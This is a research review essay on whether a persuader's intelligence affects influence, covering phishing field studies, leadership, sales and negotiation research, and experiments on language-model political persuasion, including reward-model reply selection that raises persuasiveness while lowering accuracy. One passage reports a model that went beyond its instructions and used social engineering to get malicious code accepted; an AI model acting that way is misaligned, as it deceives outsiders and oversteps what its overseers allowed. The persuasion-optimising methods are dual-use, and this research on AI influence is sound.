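Researchers can use phishing emails, which impersonate a trusted sender to get a click or a password, to approach everyone equally often. In *Phishing vulnerability compounded by older age, apolipoprotein E e4 genotype* (2024), Pehlivanoglu, Shoenfelt and colleagues gave cognitive tests to 182 adults aged 18 to 90. They also sent 60 simulated phishing emails to each participant's own inbox over 30 days, without telling participants which emails were part of the study. Older people were more likely to open the emails, click or enter information.

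Of the seven abilities tested, including reasoning and memory, only working memory mattered, and only among older carriers of a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease. This evidence is thin because just 46 participants of any age carried the variant, and with seven abilities tested, one result at p = 0.042 could well be chance. The lack of any general advantage for better reasoners is still notable, because differences in exposure can't explain it here.

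The message can matter a great deal, since a student who ignores a fake prize may still panic about losing a place in a class. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026), a review of such experiments, describes one with 7,225 undergraduates in which 13.3 percent clicked on average, but 37.3 percent clicked on an email that threatened their course registration.

Language models can now write such messages for each target, but no field trial from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested whether people with greater thinking ability resist them better. The closest is *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (2025), which sent AI-written phishing emails to 108 older volunteers and deceived some of them, but mainly tested the models' safeguards. Ethics is one obstacle to such trials. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) cites ethical concerns about testing personalised messages on the people they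 target, and had participants rate emails instead. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) also used ratings, and told participants that the messages were simulated. People who know a message may be fake are more alert than people going through their email as usual.

Researchers have tested training in the field, though with a human caller. Kieffer and Mottola describe a 90-minute workshop that taught people to recognise fraudsters' tactics and check a seller's credentials. Three days later, an experienced telemarketer rang them, as well as people who had signed up for the following week's session, and offered to send information about an oil and gas investment. Eighteen percent of those who had taken the workshop agreed, compared with 36 percent of those still waiting for it. Both groups had chosen to attend, so a difference in motivation is unlikely to explain the result. The test doesn't show how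 long the effect lasts, or whether the workshop made people better at spotting fraud or just more likely to refuse any sales call.

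## Leaders, sellers, negotiators and liars: does the persuader's intelligence matter?

In the studies of soldiers, students and pensioners, researchers mostly compared targets who faced the same persuader. Evidence about the persuader's intelligence comes mainly from research on work, because leading, selling and negotiating all depend on influencing people. This research measures job success well but rarely records whether anyone's beliefs changed.

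### Too clever for the audience?

In 1985 the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton proposed that intelligence helps people influence a group only up to a point, beyond which more intelligence makes them less influential. His *Abstracts 1-199*, a list of his publications, describes four versions of the theory, each adding an assumption to the one before. *Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?* (Antonakis, House and Simonton, 2017) explains how these versions work.

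In the first version, people accept influence from those who seem better at solving problems than they are, so a speaker's influence depends on the share of the group they outscore. On an IQ scale with a standard deviation of 16, a person with an IQ of 100 outscores 50 percent of people, one with 116 outscores 84 percent, and one with 132 outscores 98 percent. The first 16 IQ points above 100 add 34 percentage points, and the next 16 add only 14. Influence levels off above an IQ of about 120 but never falls.

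The second version adds that listeners must understand the speaker, and assumes that they cannot follow anyone more than about 16 IQ points above them. A speaker with an IQ of 108 can then influence people between 92 and 108, who make up 38 percent of the population. No other 16-point band contains as many people, so 108 is the best score to have. A speaker with an IQ of 140 can influence only people between 124 and 140, about 6 percent.

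The third version takes account of listeners who are more intelligent than the speaker and may challenge what they hear. Simonton subtracts these critics:

net influence = share of the group up to 16 points below the speaker − share of the group above the speaker

| Speaker's IQ | Less able listeners who can follow | Abler listeners who may criticise | Net influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 34% | 50% | −16 |
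| 108 | 38% | 31% | 7 |
| 119 | 31% | 12% | 19 |
| 124 | 24% | 7% | 17 |
| 140 | 6% | 1% | 5 |

A speaker with an IQ of 119 loses some of the less able listeners that a speaker with 108 can reach, but escapes many more critics. To find the exact peak, let z be the speaker's distance above the average in standard deviations, and let Φ(z) be the share of a bell curve that lies below z. The formula becomes:

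net influence = [Φ(z) − Φ(z − 1)] − [1 − Φ(z)]

This is largest where the bell curve is half as high at z as at z − 1, which happens at z = 0.5 + ln 2, or about 1.19. The predicted peak is therefore about 1.2 standard deviations above the average.

The fourth version uses the group's average IQ instead of the population's. In a group with an average IQ of 110, the most influential person should have an IQ of about 129. In a group that averages 100, that person's IQ would be ten points too high for the most influence. The best gap between a leader's IQ and the group's average is about 8 points if members mainly want good relations and emotional support, and up to 20 if they mainly want someone to solve problems.

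Simonton's theory is much like McGuire's. Too wide a gap in intelligence between speaker and listener lowers reception, and listeners who are more intelligent than the speaker are less likely to yield. The gap itself also matters in this theory, but in the opposite direction to the usual fear, because a persuader far more intelligent than the target does badly.

The 16-point limit on understanding is an assumption, but if listeners could follow people up to 32 points above them, the peak would move only from an IQ of 119 to about 122. The limit has more effect beyond the peak, where a speaker with an IQ of 140 has less than a third of the peak influence under the 16-point limit and about half of it under the 32-point limit.

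A more doubtful assumption is that very intelligent speakers do not simplify what they say. Antonakis and colleagues accept that if such speakers could simplify without putting anyone off, the first version would apply and influence would never fall as intelligence rose. They argue that a simplified message may seem condescending to less able listeners and unsophisticated to everyone else. That is plausible for a speech to a mixed audience, but in a private conversation an intelligent person who explains things well can pitch the argument at one listener's level without disappointing anyone else. The theory therefore gives much less reason to expect high intelligence to reduce influence in one-to-one persuasion, which is how most fraudsters and chatbots work.

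### How colleagues rated 379 managers

Antonakis and colleagues ran what they describe as the first direct test of the theory. They studied 379 middle managers, nearly all from seven multinational companies. They had IQ scores for 171 of them, averaging about 111, from a supervised 12-minute test. About eight people, mostly subordinates but also some peers and the manager's boss, rated each manager anonymously. The companies' personnel offices supplied the raters' names so that managers could not choose their own. The questionnaire covered ten kinds of behaviour that people associate with effective leaders, such as inspiring others, setting strategy and helping staff do their work.

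The researchers assumed that the managers' subordinates had an average IQ of about 106, based on the test publisher's figures for clerks and office workers. They added 1.2 standard deviations, or 18 points on the scale they used, and predicted that ratings would peak at a manager IQ of 124. They adjusted for the managers' personality, age and sex, and for company, country and year. For eight of the ten behaviours, ratings rose with IQ up to about 120 and then fell. The difference between 120 and 124 could easily be due to chance. The researchers also predicted the reverse pattern for bad leadership, such as avoiding decisions, but did not find it.

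The fall in ratings at the highest IQs is based on few people. If the managers' scores follow a bell curve, about 38 of the 171 were above the peak and only about 10 were above 130. IQ also explained only about 4 percent of the differences in ratings beyond what personality, age and sex explained, and nearly all of that came from the curved part of the relationship between IQ and ratings.

The researchers also did not measure the subordinates' intelligence, so they could not test whether the gap between managers and subordinates was what mattered. To explain the lower peak, they suggest that subordinates may have averaged 102 instead of 106, or that these managers' jobs involved more emotional support than they had assumed. Both explanations are reasonable, but they show that the theory can fit a wide range of results. Even with subordinates averaging 106, its different versions predict a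 peak anywhere from 114 to 126.

The way people become managers might explain part of the fall in ratings. If companies promote people who are either very clever or very good with others, the cleverest managers will tend to have weaker social skills than other managers, even if the two qualities are unrelated in the population. Their low ratings would then come from those weaker skills rather than from their intelligence. Adjusting for personality corrects for this only to the extent that a personality questionnaire captures social skills.

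The main limit of this evidence on persuasion is that raters described how a manager behaved, but nobody recorded whether the manager had changed anyone's mind. A manager could convince the whole staff that job cuts were necessary and still get poor ratings for it.

Most earlier studies had looked for a straight-line relationship between intelligence and influence. Antonakis and colleagues cite a 2004 meta-analysis of these studies by Judge, Colbert and Ilies, which estimated a correlation of 0.17 between a leader's tested intelligence and how effective other people think the leader is. With that correlation, a leader in the top half for intelligence has about a 55 percent chance of being in the top half for perceived effectiveness. If influence rises and then falls as intelligence increases, a straight line will understate how much intelligence helps below the peak.

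American presidents allow a rough comparison between popularity and job performance. According to Antonakis and colleagues, the brightest presidents won office by the narrowest margins, but estimates of presidents' intelligence correlate at 0.55 with historians' ratings of their performance. This would fit a theory in which voters distrust leaders they cannot understand. However, nobody gave these presidents an IQ test, and historians may rate a president more highly if he seems brilliant. In an experiment Simonton published in 1986, people judging anonymous descriptions of presidents relied on much the same information as historians do, including the president's intelligence.

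### Do intelligent salespeople sell more?

Sales figures come closer to measuring influence than supervisors' ratings do, since a customer either buys or doesn't. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Predictors of Job Performance for Salespeople* (Vinchur et al., 1998) pooled studies of what predicts success in selling and analysed ratings separately from actual sales. The table gives some of the correlations it found.

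| | Supervisors' ratings | Actual sales |
|---|---|---|
| General cognitive ability | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| Age | 0.26 | −0.06 |
| Achievement (part of conscientiousness) | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| Potency (part of extraversion) | 0.28 | 0.26 |

Supervisors rated intelligent salespeople much more highly than their colleagues, though they sold hardly any more. A salesperson in the top half for intelligence had about a 63 percent chance of being in the top half for ratings, but only a 51 percent chance of being in the top half for sales. Supervisors may have been giving credit for other things that intelligent staff do well, such as learning about new products. They may also have been impressed by people who sounded clever, which would mean the salespeople influenced their supervisors more than their customers.

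A later meta-analysis by Verbeke, Dietz and Verwaal, *Drivers of Sales Performance* (2011), found more support for intelligence. Cognitive aptitude was one of five reliable predictors of performance, along with knowledge relevant to selling and the ability to adapt to the customer. The overall estimate combines different measures of performance, so it does not overturn the result for sales alone. The researchers also ask whether selling increasingly consists of passing on knowledge. If it does, intelligence could matter more in selling business software than in selling shoes.

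### Negotiating: a bigger pie or a bigger slice

A negotiator can gain at the other side's expense or through a trade that benefits both sides. When two people haggle over a used car, every dollar the seller gains is a dollar the buyer loses. In a negotiation over a job, the employer may care most about the starting date and the recruit about the salary. Each can then give way on the point that matters less to them, and both end up better off. The first kind of gain is the closer comparison for manipulation because the other side loses.

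In *On the role of personality, cognitive ability, and emotional intelligence*, Sharma, Bottom and Elfenbein (2013) pooled studies of negotiation and found that cognitive ability predicted several outcomes. This went against a long-standing view among researchers that personal traits hardly matter. The effects of personal traits were stronger in real settings than in the laboratory.

Studies that separate joint gains from gains made at the other side's expense suggest that intelligence helps mainly with joint gains. Barry and Friedman (1998), in *Bargainer Characteristics in Distributive and Integrative Negotiation*, had management students negotiate in both situations. Cognitive ability made no difference when one side's gain was the other's loss, but pairs with higher ability did markedly better when both could gain. *Individual Differences in Negotiation*, a research review, also concludes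 that intelligence and creativity help people reach agreements that benefit both sides. It found, though, that the most reliable predictors of doing well were expecting to succeed and being comfortable with negotiating.

A likely reason for the difference is that the other party wants the negotiator to find a good trade, so they cooperate with a clever idea for one. A car buyer doesn't want to pay more, and can resist a clever idea just by continuing to say no.

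Schlegel, Mehu and colleagues (2017), in *Sense and sensibility*, found that scores on a 20-minute reasoning test predicted neither the total points a pair of negotiators won nor each person's share. They paired 130 people in Switzerland, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned one member of each pair to play a recruiter and the other a job candidate. The pairs had 30 minutes to agree on eight issues, including salary, vacation days and moving expenses. Their interests were directly opposed on two issues and identical on two, and on the other four they could gain by trading concessions. Each participant earned money according to the points they won.

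Skill at reading emotions did make a difference. Participants had watched 83 short clips of actors and chosen which of 14 emotions each one was expressing. When the recruiter was good at this, the pair earned more in total, but the extra went to the candidate, who also found the recruiter more likeable. The researchers ran many comparisons and the result depended on which role a person played, so it needs to be replicated. Still, it goes against the idea that someone who can read other people will use the skill to exploit them.

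Some effective tactics, such as expressing anger, don't require great intelligence. *The Role of Affect, Personality, and Intelligence in Negotiation* (Sharma, 2015) pooled research on emotions and found that negotiators who expressed anger won larger concessions. They also lost the other side's trust and willingness to work with them again, which matters less to a swindler who doesn't plan to deal with the same person twice.

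### Manipulators and liars

*A Meta-Analytic Review of the Dark Triad–Intelligence Connection* (O'Boyle and colleagues, 2013) pooled 48 samples and found correlations close to zero between intelligence and the three "dark triad" traits: narcissism, Machiavellianism (a cynical readiness to use other people) and psychopathy (callousness combined with impulsiveness). This supports neither the idea that people who like to manipulate others are unusually intelligent, nor the idea that they are less intelligent than average and manipulate because they cannot get what they want by other means.

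This result is about who is inclined to manipulate, and is little evidence of who is good at it. The inclination does not reliably bring success either. Barry and Friedman cite one study in which highly Machiavellian people negotiated better results than others, and another in which they negotiated worse ones.

In *"You Can't Kid a Kidder"* (2012), Wright, Berry and Bird directly measured how well people lie. About fifty adults played a game in small groups. Each person gave their opinion on various subjects, sometimes lying, and the others judged whether it was a lie. Neither intelligence nor emotional ability predicted how well people lied. People who lied well were also better at catching other people's lies, which suggests a skill at deception that intelligence tests do not measure.

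A study of about fifty people would usually miss a correlation as small as the 0.17 found for leaders, so it rules out only a strong effect. The lies were also brief, and intelligence might help more in a long deception, such as an investment fraud in which the swindler has to keep a story consistent for months and answer a suspicious client's unexpected questions.

### Why are the links so weak?

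One possible reason is that researchers mostly study fairly intelligent people whose scores differ little, which makes any effect harder to detect. The managers' scores in Antonakis and colleagues' study were about 14 percent less spread out than the general population's. Correcting for a restriction of that size would raise a correlation of 0.17 between intelligence and leadership only to about 0.20. If a sample had half the normal spread, the correction would raise that correlation to about 0.33, but it would raise the 0.04 correlation between intelligence and sales only to about 0.08. A narrow range of scores could therefore hide a moderate effect on leadership, but it can't explain the result for sales.

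Schlegel and colleagues doubt that a narrow range of reasoning ability among their students explains their result, because scores varied more on the reasoning test than on the emotional tests. That comparison is not very informative, since the tests have different scales and the relevant question is whether the students varied less than the public does.

Noise in the outcomes is another possible explanation for the lack of an effect, but a weak one. A salesperson's results do depend on the territory as well as the pitch, and a negotiator's depend on the other party. But noise should hide the effects of every trait, and achievement still had a correlation of 0.41 with actual sales.

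Researchers can also reduce noise by having the same person negotiate several times. The Program on Negotiation's *In Negotiation, How Much Do Personality and Other Individual Differences Matter?* describes a study of nearly 150 business students who each negotiated with every other member of a group of four or five, using a different scenario each time. Consistent differences between individuals accounted for 46 percent of the variation in their scores. Some people were reliably better negotiators than others, but intelligence tests have been poor predictors of who those people are. Skill may vary less in persuasion, since the human persuaders in the 2026 trials against AI differed little.

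The sales and negotiation results suggest that influence depends heavily on qualities that intelligence tests do not measure. Drive predicted sales. Assertiveness and compassion predicted success in negotiation even after Sharma controlled for intelligence. However, some of these qualities are related to intelligence. In Schlegel and colleagues' study, people who reasoned better were also somewhat better at recognising emotions. Intelligence could therefore have a small indirect effect by helping people learn social skills.

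Elfenbein (2021) argues in *Individual Differences in Negotiation: A Relational Process Model* that theories need to consider both negotiators, since each one's traits affect how the other behaves. The same applies to persuasion. If Simonton is right, an IQ of 130 helps with some listeners and hurts with others, and these effects could cancel out in a study that measures only the persuader's IQ.

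None of these studies randomly paired persuaders of known IQ with targets and measured how far the targets' beliefs changed. The Swiss negotiation study assigned roles at random and tested intelligence, but it measured points scored rather than changes in belief. The lying game measured listeners' beliefs, but only about whether the speaker was sincere.

To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.17 between persuaders' IQ and their success, an experiment would need about 270 persuaders, however many targets each one talked to. To test Simonton's theory, researchers would also have to measure the targets' IQs and recruit enough persuaders who score above 130, which only about 2 percent of people do.

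## Small and large language models arguing politics

Researchers can randomly assign language models of different ability to targets, an experiment that had not been done with human persuaders. The earliest large experiments of this kind used model scale as the measure of ability.

### One message from each of 24 models

In *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) had 24 models write messages of about 200 words on ten American political issues, such as whether to abolish the electoral college. Each model wrote three messages per issue, for a total of 720. In April and May 2024, 25,982 American adults took part. Most read one of these messages, a few read one by a human author, and a control group read nothing. All then rated their agreement from 0 to 100.

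The researchers measured a model's size by its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. Twenty-two of the models were openly available and ranged from 70 million to 72 billion parameters. The team gave them all the same short post-training. The other two, GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, were leading commercial models whose developers keep their size secret. The team assumed each had 300 billion parameters, and found much the same results when it assumed a trillion.

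A message from a model of average size moved readers by 5.8 percentage points. Larger models did better, following this formula:

extra points = 1.26 × ln(larger size ÷ smaller size)

Doubling a model's size therefore adds about 0.9 points (1.26 × 0.69), whether it grows from 1 to 2 billion parameters or from 100 to 200 billion. The second doubling takes a hundred times as many extra parameters for the same gain, which is why the researchers describe sharply diminishing returns. The two commercial models were not reliably more persuasive than Qwen1.5-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters. The gain from size varied by issue and was larger for veterans' healthcare than for affirmative action.

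To find out why larger models did better, the team gave each message one point for readable English, one for staying on topic and one for arguing the assigned side. Models that averaged 2 points or fewer persuaded nobody, and persuasiveness rose steeply between 2.5 and 3. Once the researchers adjusted for this score, model size no longer reliably predicted persuasiveness. Message length, moral language and emotional language did not predict it either. The commercial models already scored 3, so the researchers expected larger models to be only slightly more persuasive.

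The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, and they warn readers to treat the conclusion as tentative. Dull and brilliant messages also both get 3 points if they are coherent, so the score cannot show whether better arguments persuade more people. The journal version, *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (2025), is more cautious than the first draft. The researchers predicted "an imminent ceiling" in the draft, but in the published abstract they conclude only that larger models "may not much increase" the effect of such messages.

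### Longer conversations and much larger models

A capable model has little room to answer objections in a 200-word message. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults, in conversations that averaged nine minutes. Conversation was more persuasive than a single written message, by 41 percent for GPT-4o and 52 percent for GPT-4.5. A month later, between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained.

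Initial training took about 64,000 times as much computing power for the largest model as for the smallest. The first column below gives the estimated gain in persuasiveness for each tenfold increase in computing power. The second doubles that figure to give the gain for a hundredfold increase, which is two tenfold increases.

| | Tenfold increase | Hundredfold increase | Plausible range for hundredfold |
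|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 1.59 points | 3.2 points | 2.1 to 4.3 |
| Open models with the same post-training | 1.83 points | 3.7 points | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Models with their developers' own post-training | 0.32 points | 0.6 points | −2.4 to 3.7 |

Larger models were clearly more persuasive when all the models had the same post-training. Among models post-trained by their developers, the gain from size was too uncertain to distinguish from zero, perhaps because differences in post-training hid an effect of size.

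Two versions of GPT-4o show how much post-training can matter. OpenAI released them in August 2024 and March 2025, and they are thought to be equal in scale. The older version moved people by 8.6 points and the newer one by 11.8, and the difference was 3.5 points when they were compared directly. The newer version also outperformed GPT-4.5 (10.5 points) and Grok-3 (9.1 points), which are both probably much larger.

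Seven months of OpenAI's post-training appears to have increased persuasiveness about as much as a hundredfold increase in computing power would. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that it did more. That is true if the comparison uses the estimate for all models (3.2 points), but not if it uses the estimate for models with the same post-training (3.7 points), which better isolates the effect of scale.

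Gaining overwhelming influence through scale alone would take an enormous amount of computing power. At 1.59 points per tenfold increase, adding 20 points would take more than twelve tenfold increases, or several trillion times the computing power. That estimate relies on the large assumption that the trend continues far beyond the models in the experiment. The researchers mention theories that people can be persuaded only so far. If those are right, the gains would shrink.

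General capability may still matter, because the experiment separates scale from post-training, and both can raise capability. OpenAI's post-training may have made GPT-4o better at many things besides persuasion, such as following a conversation or recalling relevant facts.

### Picking the most persuasive of twelve replies

Hackenburg and colleagues also tried post-training aimed at persuasion. One method trained models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. This made no reliable difference (0.26 points).

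The other method used a reward model, a second model that scores the first one's replies. The team took 56,283 conversations in which GPT-4o had tried to persuade someone and trained a copy of GPT-4o to predict, from the conversation so far, how much the person's opinion would change. In later conversations, the persuading model drafted at least twelve replies at each turn, and the target saw only the one the reward model scored highest.

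This raised the persuasiveness of the open models by 2.3 points on average. Llama-3.1-8B, which has 8 billion parameters and can run on a laptop, went from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only about 0.6 points. The researchers suggest that the commercial models' replies varied less, which would leave the reward model with little to choose from.

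The researchers take the result to mean that people with limited computing power could build highly persuasive systems. But the reward model that scored the small model's responses was a version of GPT-4o, a large model. The experiment therefore shows that a small model can do well with a large model's help, not that it can match one by itself. That distinction may not matter to a propagandist who can rent access to a large model.

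Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence also raised its persuasive effect from 8.3 points to 10.6, more than any other strategy, including storytelling and appeals to the target's moral values. Models given this instruction made many more checkable claims per conversation, which is also the main explanation for why AI persuades better than humans do.

Models were often less accurate when they were more persuasive. An AI system with web search rated 466,769 of the models' claims, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent otherwise. Its claims were accurate 12.5 percentage points less often than the older version's. The reward model lowered the open models' accuracy by 2.2 points.

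Scale did not have this cost. Among open models with the same post-training, larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate.

The false claims do not seem to be what persuaded people. When the team told a large Llama model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which took part in the research, suggests in *How do AI models persuade?* that false claims may appear because a model that keeps producing facts runs out of reliable ones and turns to weaker material.

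The targets faced something even closer to manipulation in the 500 conversations that the team expected to be the most persuasive, given the model, instructions and training. These conversations moved people by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points if they had disagreed at the start. They contained about 22 checkable claims each, of which 30 percent were inaccurate. That is six or seven inaccurate claims in a short conversation, compared with about one in the average conversation. A target would need to know the subject well to catch them all.

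### Are more capable models more persuasive?

Scale has become a poor measure of capability because it reflects only initial training. Developers have made much of their recent progress by training models further on difficult problems and letting them reason at length before they answer. The newest models in the conversation experiments date from early 2025, so those experiments provide little direct evidence about the models of late 2026.

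*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies that compared models with human persuaders, but it does not settle the matter either. It found no overall difference in persuasiveness between models and people, and no significant difference between OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-4 families and Anthropic's Claude 3 family (p = 0.596).

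That comparison rests on only 12 estimates, five for the GPT-3 family, four for GPT-4 and three for Claude. All of the GPT-3 estimates came from single messages and all of the Claude estimates from conversations, so any difference between the two could come from the format. When Hölbling and colleagues adjusted for format and subject, GPT-3 models appeared more persuasive than GPT-4 models. They caution that an analysis with so many factors and so few studies can find patterns that aren't real.

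A direct comparison of newer models gives better evidence. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, randomly assigned 19,145 people to models from four developers or to a control group. The models argued about the minimum wage or college tuition for illegal immigrants. The researchers measured how many more people ended up on the model's side in the groups assigned to models than in the control group, so their figures can't be compared with average shifts on a 100-point scale.

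In the second of Chen and colleagues' two experiments, in November 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an effect of 18.7 percentage points, GPT-5 15.6, Gemini 3 14.7 and Grok 4 11.8. They conclude that recent gains in general capability have made models substantially more persuasive, but they don't compare persuasiveness with any capability score. Grok 4 also fits their conclusion poorly, because it was the least persuasive model overall despite having scored about twice as high as OpenAI's earlier o3 model on Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test of expert knowledge.

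Their data do allow a rough check. Grok 4 took part in both experiments, so the models that changed between them can be compared with it. The table shows how many percentage points each of the other models was ahead of Grok 4.

| | Immigration, August 2025 | Immigration, November 2025 | Minimum wage, August 2025 | Minimum wage, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, then Sonnet 4.5 | 3.6 | 7.3 | 3.2 | 6.0 |
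| GPT-4.1, then GPT-5 | 0.2 | 3.8 | −1.0 | 3.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, then Gemini 3 | 2.1 | 3.2 | 1.4 | 2.9 |

The newer model had the larger lead in all six comparisons, as one would expect if capability helps. This is weaker evidence than six independent comparisons would be, because they all measure leads over Grok 4. If Grok 4 did badly by chance in November, every lead would have grown. The experiments also differed in that each model argued one fixed side of an issue in August but always argued against the target's own view in November.

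The instructions made at least as much difference as the choice of model. GPT-5 had an effect of 20.4 points when simply told to persuade and 11.0 when told to rely on information. That 9.4-point gap is larger than the 6.9-point gap between the best and worst models. The same information instructions had worked best for Hackenburg and colleagues, and they still seemed to help Claude and Grok. GPT-5 could easily have ranked first or last if it had been tested with only one set of instructions.

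*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) gives more direct support to the idea that capability matters. It summarises an experiment by Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI in which models tried to shift people's opinions on nine controversial topics. More capable models were much more successful, especially those that reason before answering, while weaker models often strengthened people's original views. However, the most capable models usually also have the most elaborate post-training, so the post-training could be the real cause of their success.

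A cleaner test would take one model at several stages of its post-training, measure its general ability at each stage, and give every version the same instructions and similar targets. The existing results make it likely that more capable models are somewhat more persuasive, but a model's rank in persuasiveness can also depend on how it was trained or instructed to argue.

### Does it help to know the target?

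A more capable persuader might also be better at working out what will persuade a particular person. Hackenburg and colleagues tested how much knowledge about the target helps by giving it to the models. In some conversations, the model had the target's starting opinion and their written reasons for it. In the most detailed version, the reward model also had the target's age, gender, education, ideology, party and political knowledge, among other details, and used them to choose replies.

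Personalisation of this kind added 0.43 points on average (plausible range 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than one point. The comparison probably understates the value of knowing the target, because a model without the extra details could still respond to what the person wrote during the conversation. Akbulut and colleagues note that other research on personalisation has produced conflicting results.

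Models can also persuade people without much insight into their minds. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026), OpenAI's o3 and human persuaders tried to influence either people or a "rational bot", a program that changed its choice only when the information it received justified the change. Humans could learn to persuade the bot, but o3 could not. o3 did better than the human persuaders when the targets were people, but its advantage was reliable only when the persuader already knew what the target knew and wanted. It tended to give a lot of information without finding out what the target needed to hear, which worked better on people than on the bot.

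AISI has separately tested how well 35 models infer hidden facts about people, using a detective game from the research programme that its *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) reviews. A high score would not by itself show that a model is a strong persuader, because the game does not measure whether anyone changes their mind. In a political conversation, even perfect knowledge of the details that Hackenburg and colleagues supplied would probably add less than a point to a model's persuasive effect.

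Such knowledge could help far more in fraud. A scammer who can tell that someone has recently been widowed, or is waiting for a tax refund, knows whom to approach and what story to tell. The political experiments could not detect this advantage because the researchers chose every model's target and topic. Outside such experiments, a model may choose both itself. AISI reports that in the summer of 2026, a model working on a cyber security challenge went beyond its instructions and used social engineering to try to get an open-source project's maintainer to accept malicious code.

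## AI against champion debaters and professional canvassers

Comparing language models with one another doesn't show whether they persuade better than a capable person. Hölbling and colleagues pooled seven studies and found no overall difference in persuasiveness between models and people. In most early experiments, though, the human persuaders had nothing to gain from succeeding.

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid human persuaders for results. Quiz takers answered ten two-choice questions while chatting with one of these persuaders or with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The persuader had to argue for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. When the persuader argued for a wrong answer, people chose it 46 percent of the time with Claude and 35 percent with a human. For right answers,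 the figures were 89 and 85 percent, but there was less room for a difference because both were close to 100.

Those human persuaders were still ordinary volunteers. Hackenburg and colleagues looked for much stronger opponents for the AI. Their paper *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (June 2026, revised November 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations, 6,923 targets and 295 human persuaders.

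### Four kinds of opponent

In the first three experiments, targets rated one of ten British policy proposals, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Each proposal included its main drawback. For example, one was to raise the state pension age, even though this would keep more people with demanding jobs at work until they were nearly 70. The researchers randomly assigned each target an AI or a human persuader and did not tell them which.

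The first group of human persuaders were random members of the public. The second group had won a four-round online persuasion tournament, and the third had debated at world championship level. The experts chose their issues, researched them beforehand, practised for hours and could win £1,000 bonuses. For the third experiment, the researchers hired 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. They earned £140 an hour and received the issues a week in advance.

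AI was more persuasive than every human group. The last column of the table gives a rough estimate of how far each group moved its targets, which is AI's average effect, about 12.9 points, minus its lead over that group.

| Human persuaders | AI's lead | Humans' own effect |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 8.2 points | about 5 points |
| Tournament winners | 5.6 points | about 7 points |
| Elite debaters | 4.6 points | about 8 points |
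| Professional canvassers | 5.9 points | about 7 points |

AI's lead over the elite debaters (4.6 points) was larger than the debaters' lead over random laypeople (3.6 points). The professional canvassers did no better than people who had won an online tournament.

Individual persuaders within each group also differed little. If people hardly differ in how persuasive they are, no trait of theirs, including intelligence, can matter much. That may be another reason studies of salespeople and negotiators found such weak links with intelligence.

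The experiments are less able to rule out a few exceptional individuals. The researchers aimed for about 1,000 conversations per group, or about 23 for each of the 43 debaters in the second experiment. If the results of single conversations have a standard deviation of 20 points, a debater's average over 23 of them has a standard error of about 4 points. Chance could easily hide a debater's true 4-point advantage over the others, and it could also make an ordinary debater look exceptional.

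Those 43 debaters had all taken part in the first experiment and came back to use a coaching tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They could practise against it, read its instructions and see how far each of their own conversations had moved the target. The tool also showed what the AI would have written at any point in those conversations. The debaters improved, but AI still led them by 4.1 points.

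### Real money

The fourth experiment tested whether the lead extends to behaviour. Targets could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking with Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 canvassers. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised £824,297 for that charity between 2016 and 2023. In the June version of the paper, the AI raised the average donation by 17.2 pence and the canvassers by 6.4 pence, compared with an unrelated chat.

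In the revised paper, the AI's effect is more than three times the canvassers'. That ratio is uncertain because, in the June analysis, the canvassers' effect could plausibly have ranged from zero to 12.8 pence. The 10.8 pence gap between AI and canvassers is more certain, with a plausible range of 6.4 to 15.1 pence.

Linch (2026) objects in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* that decisions about fractions of a pound may be weak evidence about real donations. The firm's own record supports the objection, since its canvassers had raised an average of £36.50 from each donor, who gave their own money rather than a bonus a researcher had just handed them.

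The AI had instructions to use only one strategy, giving concrete facts about what a donation achieves. Targets still rated it above the canvassers on all seven mechanisms that the researchers thought might drive giving, including emotional appeal. The AI may have been good at all of them, or people who had decided to give may have looked back on the whole conversation more warmly.

### Slowing the AI down

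To find out where AI's lead came from, the researchers added a restricted AI to the second experiment. It had to match the debaters' averages from the first experiment, writing messages of about 51 words and waiting about 92 seconds before sending each one. These limits reduced AI's lead over the coached debaters from 4.1 points to zero.

The models were bad at keeping to a word limit. Some habitually wrote too much and others too little, so the researchers reset each model's limit every day with a formula:

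new limit = (51 − share of conversations done × average length so far) ÷ (1 − share of conversations done)

If a model had averaged 60 words by the halfway point, its new limit would be (51 − 0.5 × 60) ÷ 0.5, or 42 words. This adjustment brought the overall average close to the debaters' average, but single conversations could still be well above or below it.

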